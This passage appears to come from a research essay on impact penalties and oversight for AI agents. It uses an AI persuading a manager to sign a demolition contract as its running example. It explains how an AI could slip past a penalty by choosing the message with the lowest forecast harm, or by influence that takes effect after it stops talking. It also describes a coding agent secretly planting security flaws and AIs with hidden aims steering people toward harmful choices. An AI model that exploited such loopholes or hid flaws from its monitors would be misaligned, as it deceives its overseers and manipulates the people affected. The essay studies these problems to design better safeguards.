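But forecasts that are accurate on average are enough only if the AI doesn't use them to choose its messages. Suppose it drafts ten memos, each of which would actually raise the chance of a signature by 50 percentage points. The forecasts for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the AI picks the draft with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about 19 points on average. The AI is then penalized for about 19 points of expected harm instead of 50, even though the forecasts are correct on average across the ten drafts. None of the studies above tested messages selected in this way.

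There is also a step from belief to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, compared 15 versions of a persuasive AI. They found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version changed people's support for a petition and how many more people it got to sign. In a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant. These figures compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so they don't show that Dana's beliefs are irrelevant to what she signs. But they do mean a designer can't assume that the memo that changes the most minds will also produce the most signatures.

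To settle the question, researchers would have to use a model to predict, before each message, how likely the person is to take some binding step. The AI would choose among messages under a penalty based on these predictions, and the researchers would compare the predictions with what people then did.

### Whether AI systems get people to act

The loophole matters in practice only if AI systems can change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 14,779 adults in Britain and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic as a placebo. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and only completed signatures counted.

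| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Choosing the petition's organization over another charity for a donation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of a bonus payment donated | +4.9 points | – |

In the second experiment, a strategy that combined several techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Giving information about the issue increased it the least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the best ways to change opinions. The effect on behavior was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If this holds in offices, a persuasive AI would have most success with managers who already leaned towards demolition.

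Like Dana, the participants sign after the AI has stopped talking, so an AI with the stepwise baseline and no forecast would receive no penalty for the additional signatures. However, the researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes very little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects extend to decisions with higher stakes, such as signing a demolition contract.

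*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than that. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from the same firm as before tried to persuade people to donate real money to charity, and the AI again did better.

The results look different when nobody tells the AI to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice, but they gave an average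 of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences in giving was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a drop of about £10 due to the AI's advice to a rise of about £1, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

The conversations may explain why so little changed. The AI affirmed people's plans in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the people it was advising.

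An AI whose reward depends on Dana's signature falls between these cases. It has no instruction to persuade her, but its training favors whatever makes her sign. The trials with instructions show what such an AI could achieve if it learned to persuade, and the lottery study shows that ordinary advice need not have that effect. None of these studies trained a model on what people did after the conversation. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer by giving AI systems hidden aims. Shen and colleagues report that its participants moved towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions, and that a hidden aim alone worked nearly as well as explicit psychological strategies.

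How long the influence lasts also matters, because the stepwise baseline misses only what continues after the AI stops. Shen and colleagues took their second rating immediately after the conversation, so their data don't show whether the influence lasted. They cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. That influence was beneficial, but the study shows that a changed belief can persist without further prompting.

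### What current designs have tested

These persuasion trials involved no impact penalty. Three recent designs do compare an agent's action with doing nothing or with a safe substitute.

Tong and colleagues' 2025 agent applies the one-step comparison with idling to another person's prospects as well as its own. It estimates the other person's prospects from its own experience. This works for someone trapped in a vat, because the agent can get trapped in one too, but it would work less well for a manager deciding about a warehouse. The trapped person also never moves, so the tests involve no human reactions.

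Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility to the supervision of a strong AI by weaker ones. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each action the AI might take. The penalty for action $a$ is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action $a_0$:

$$\Delta(s, a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0)\big|.$$

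The AI takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\, \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own score for the action. The weight $\lambda_t$ then changes according to what happened:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of loss the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a harmful outcome raises the weight by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Overman and Bayati prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run rate of loss can't exceed $\alpha$, whatever situations the AI encounters.

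In their main test, a coding agent worked on 300 software problems. In about half of them, it had a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model. With a target of 10%, flawed code got through in 9.7% of cases, compared with 55% without oversight. The share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 15.3%. In a text-based adventure game, an agent with the same target committed ethical violations in 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% for an unconstrained agent.

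Because the weight responds to observed outcomes, this method depends less on forecasts than an inaction rollout does. But the proof assumes that the baseline action causes no loss in any state. The warehouse example breaks that assumption, because once Dana has the memo, idling leads to a demolition nine times out of ten.

A designer could instead assign the loss to the memo when the building falls, since the proof allows for late feedback. A delay of up to $D$ steps adds $D/(t+1)$ to the limit on the average loss. A 250-step delay between the memo and the demolition still adds 10 percentage points after 2,500 steps. Someone also has to trace the demolition back to the memo. This difficulty didn't arise in the tests, because the software problems were independent of one another and the game counted violations action by action.

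Chen proposes charging agents relative to a safe default fixed by contract, and adds a budget. The agent may act only if a cautious upper estimate of the charge fits within its remaining budget. If none of these estimates is too low, total charges can't exceed the initial budget. Chen also proves that an agent can't lower the total by splitting an action into smaller ones within the same contractual category. The charges cancel in the same way as in the earlier example, where the AI can't lower its total by giving ten hints instead of one memo.

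For influence on people, the hard part is the upper estimate. Suppose forecasts of the expected damage from a memo have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. An estimate that is high enough in 95% of cases must add about 33 points to the forecast. Three such memos would use up a budget of 100 even if all of them proved harmless. Chen presents only theory and describes companion experiments involving databases, refunds and replayed tool use.

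No one has tested any of these three designs with people who respond to the agent and then commit themselves. Researchers could adapt the petition experiments to do this. The AI would earn a reward for each binding commitment, including harmful ones, and different groups of participants would meet AIs trained with different baselines. The researchers would count the harmful commitments and record whether the AI helped people withdraw from them. They would also need to give the AI a way to prevent people from committing at all, because otherwise the experiment couldn't detect clinginess.
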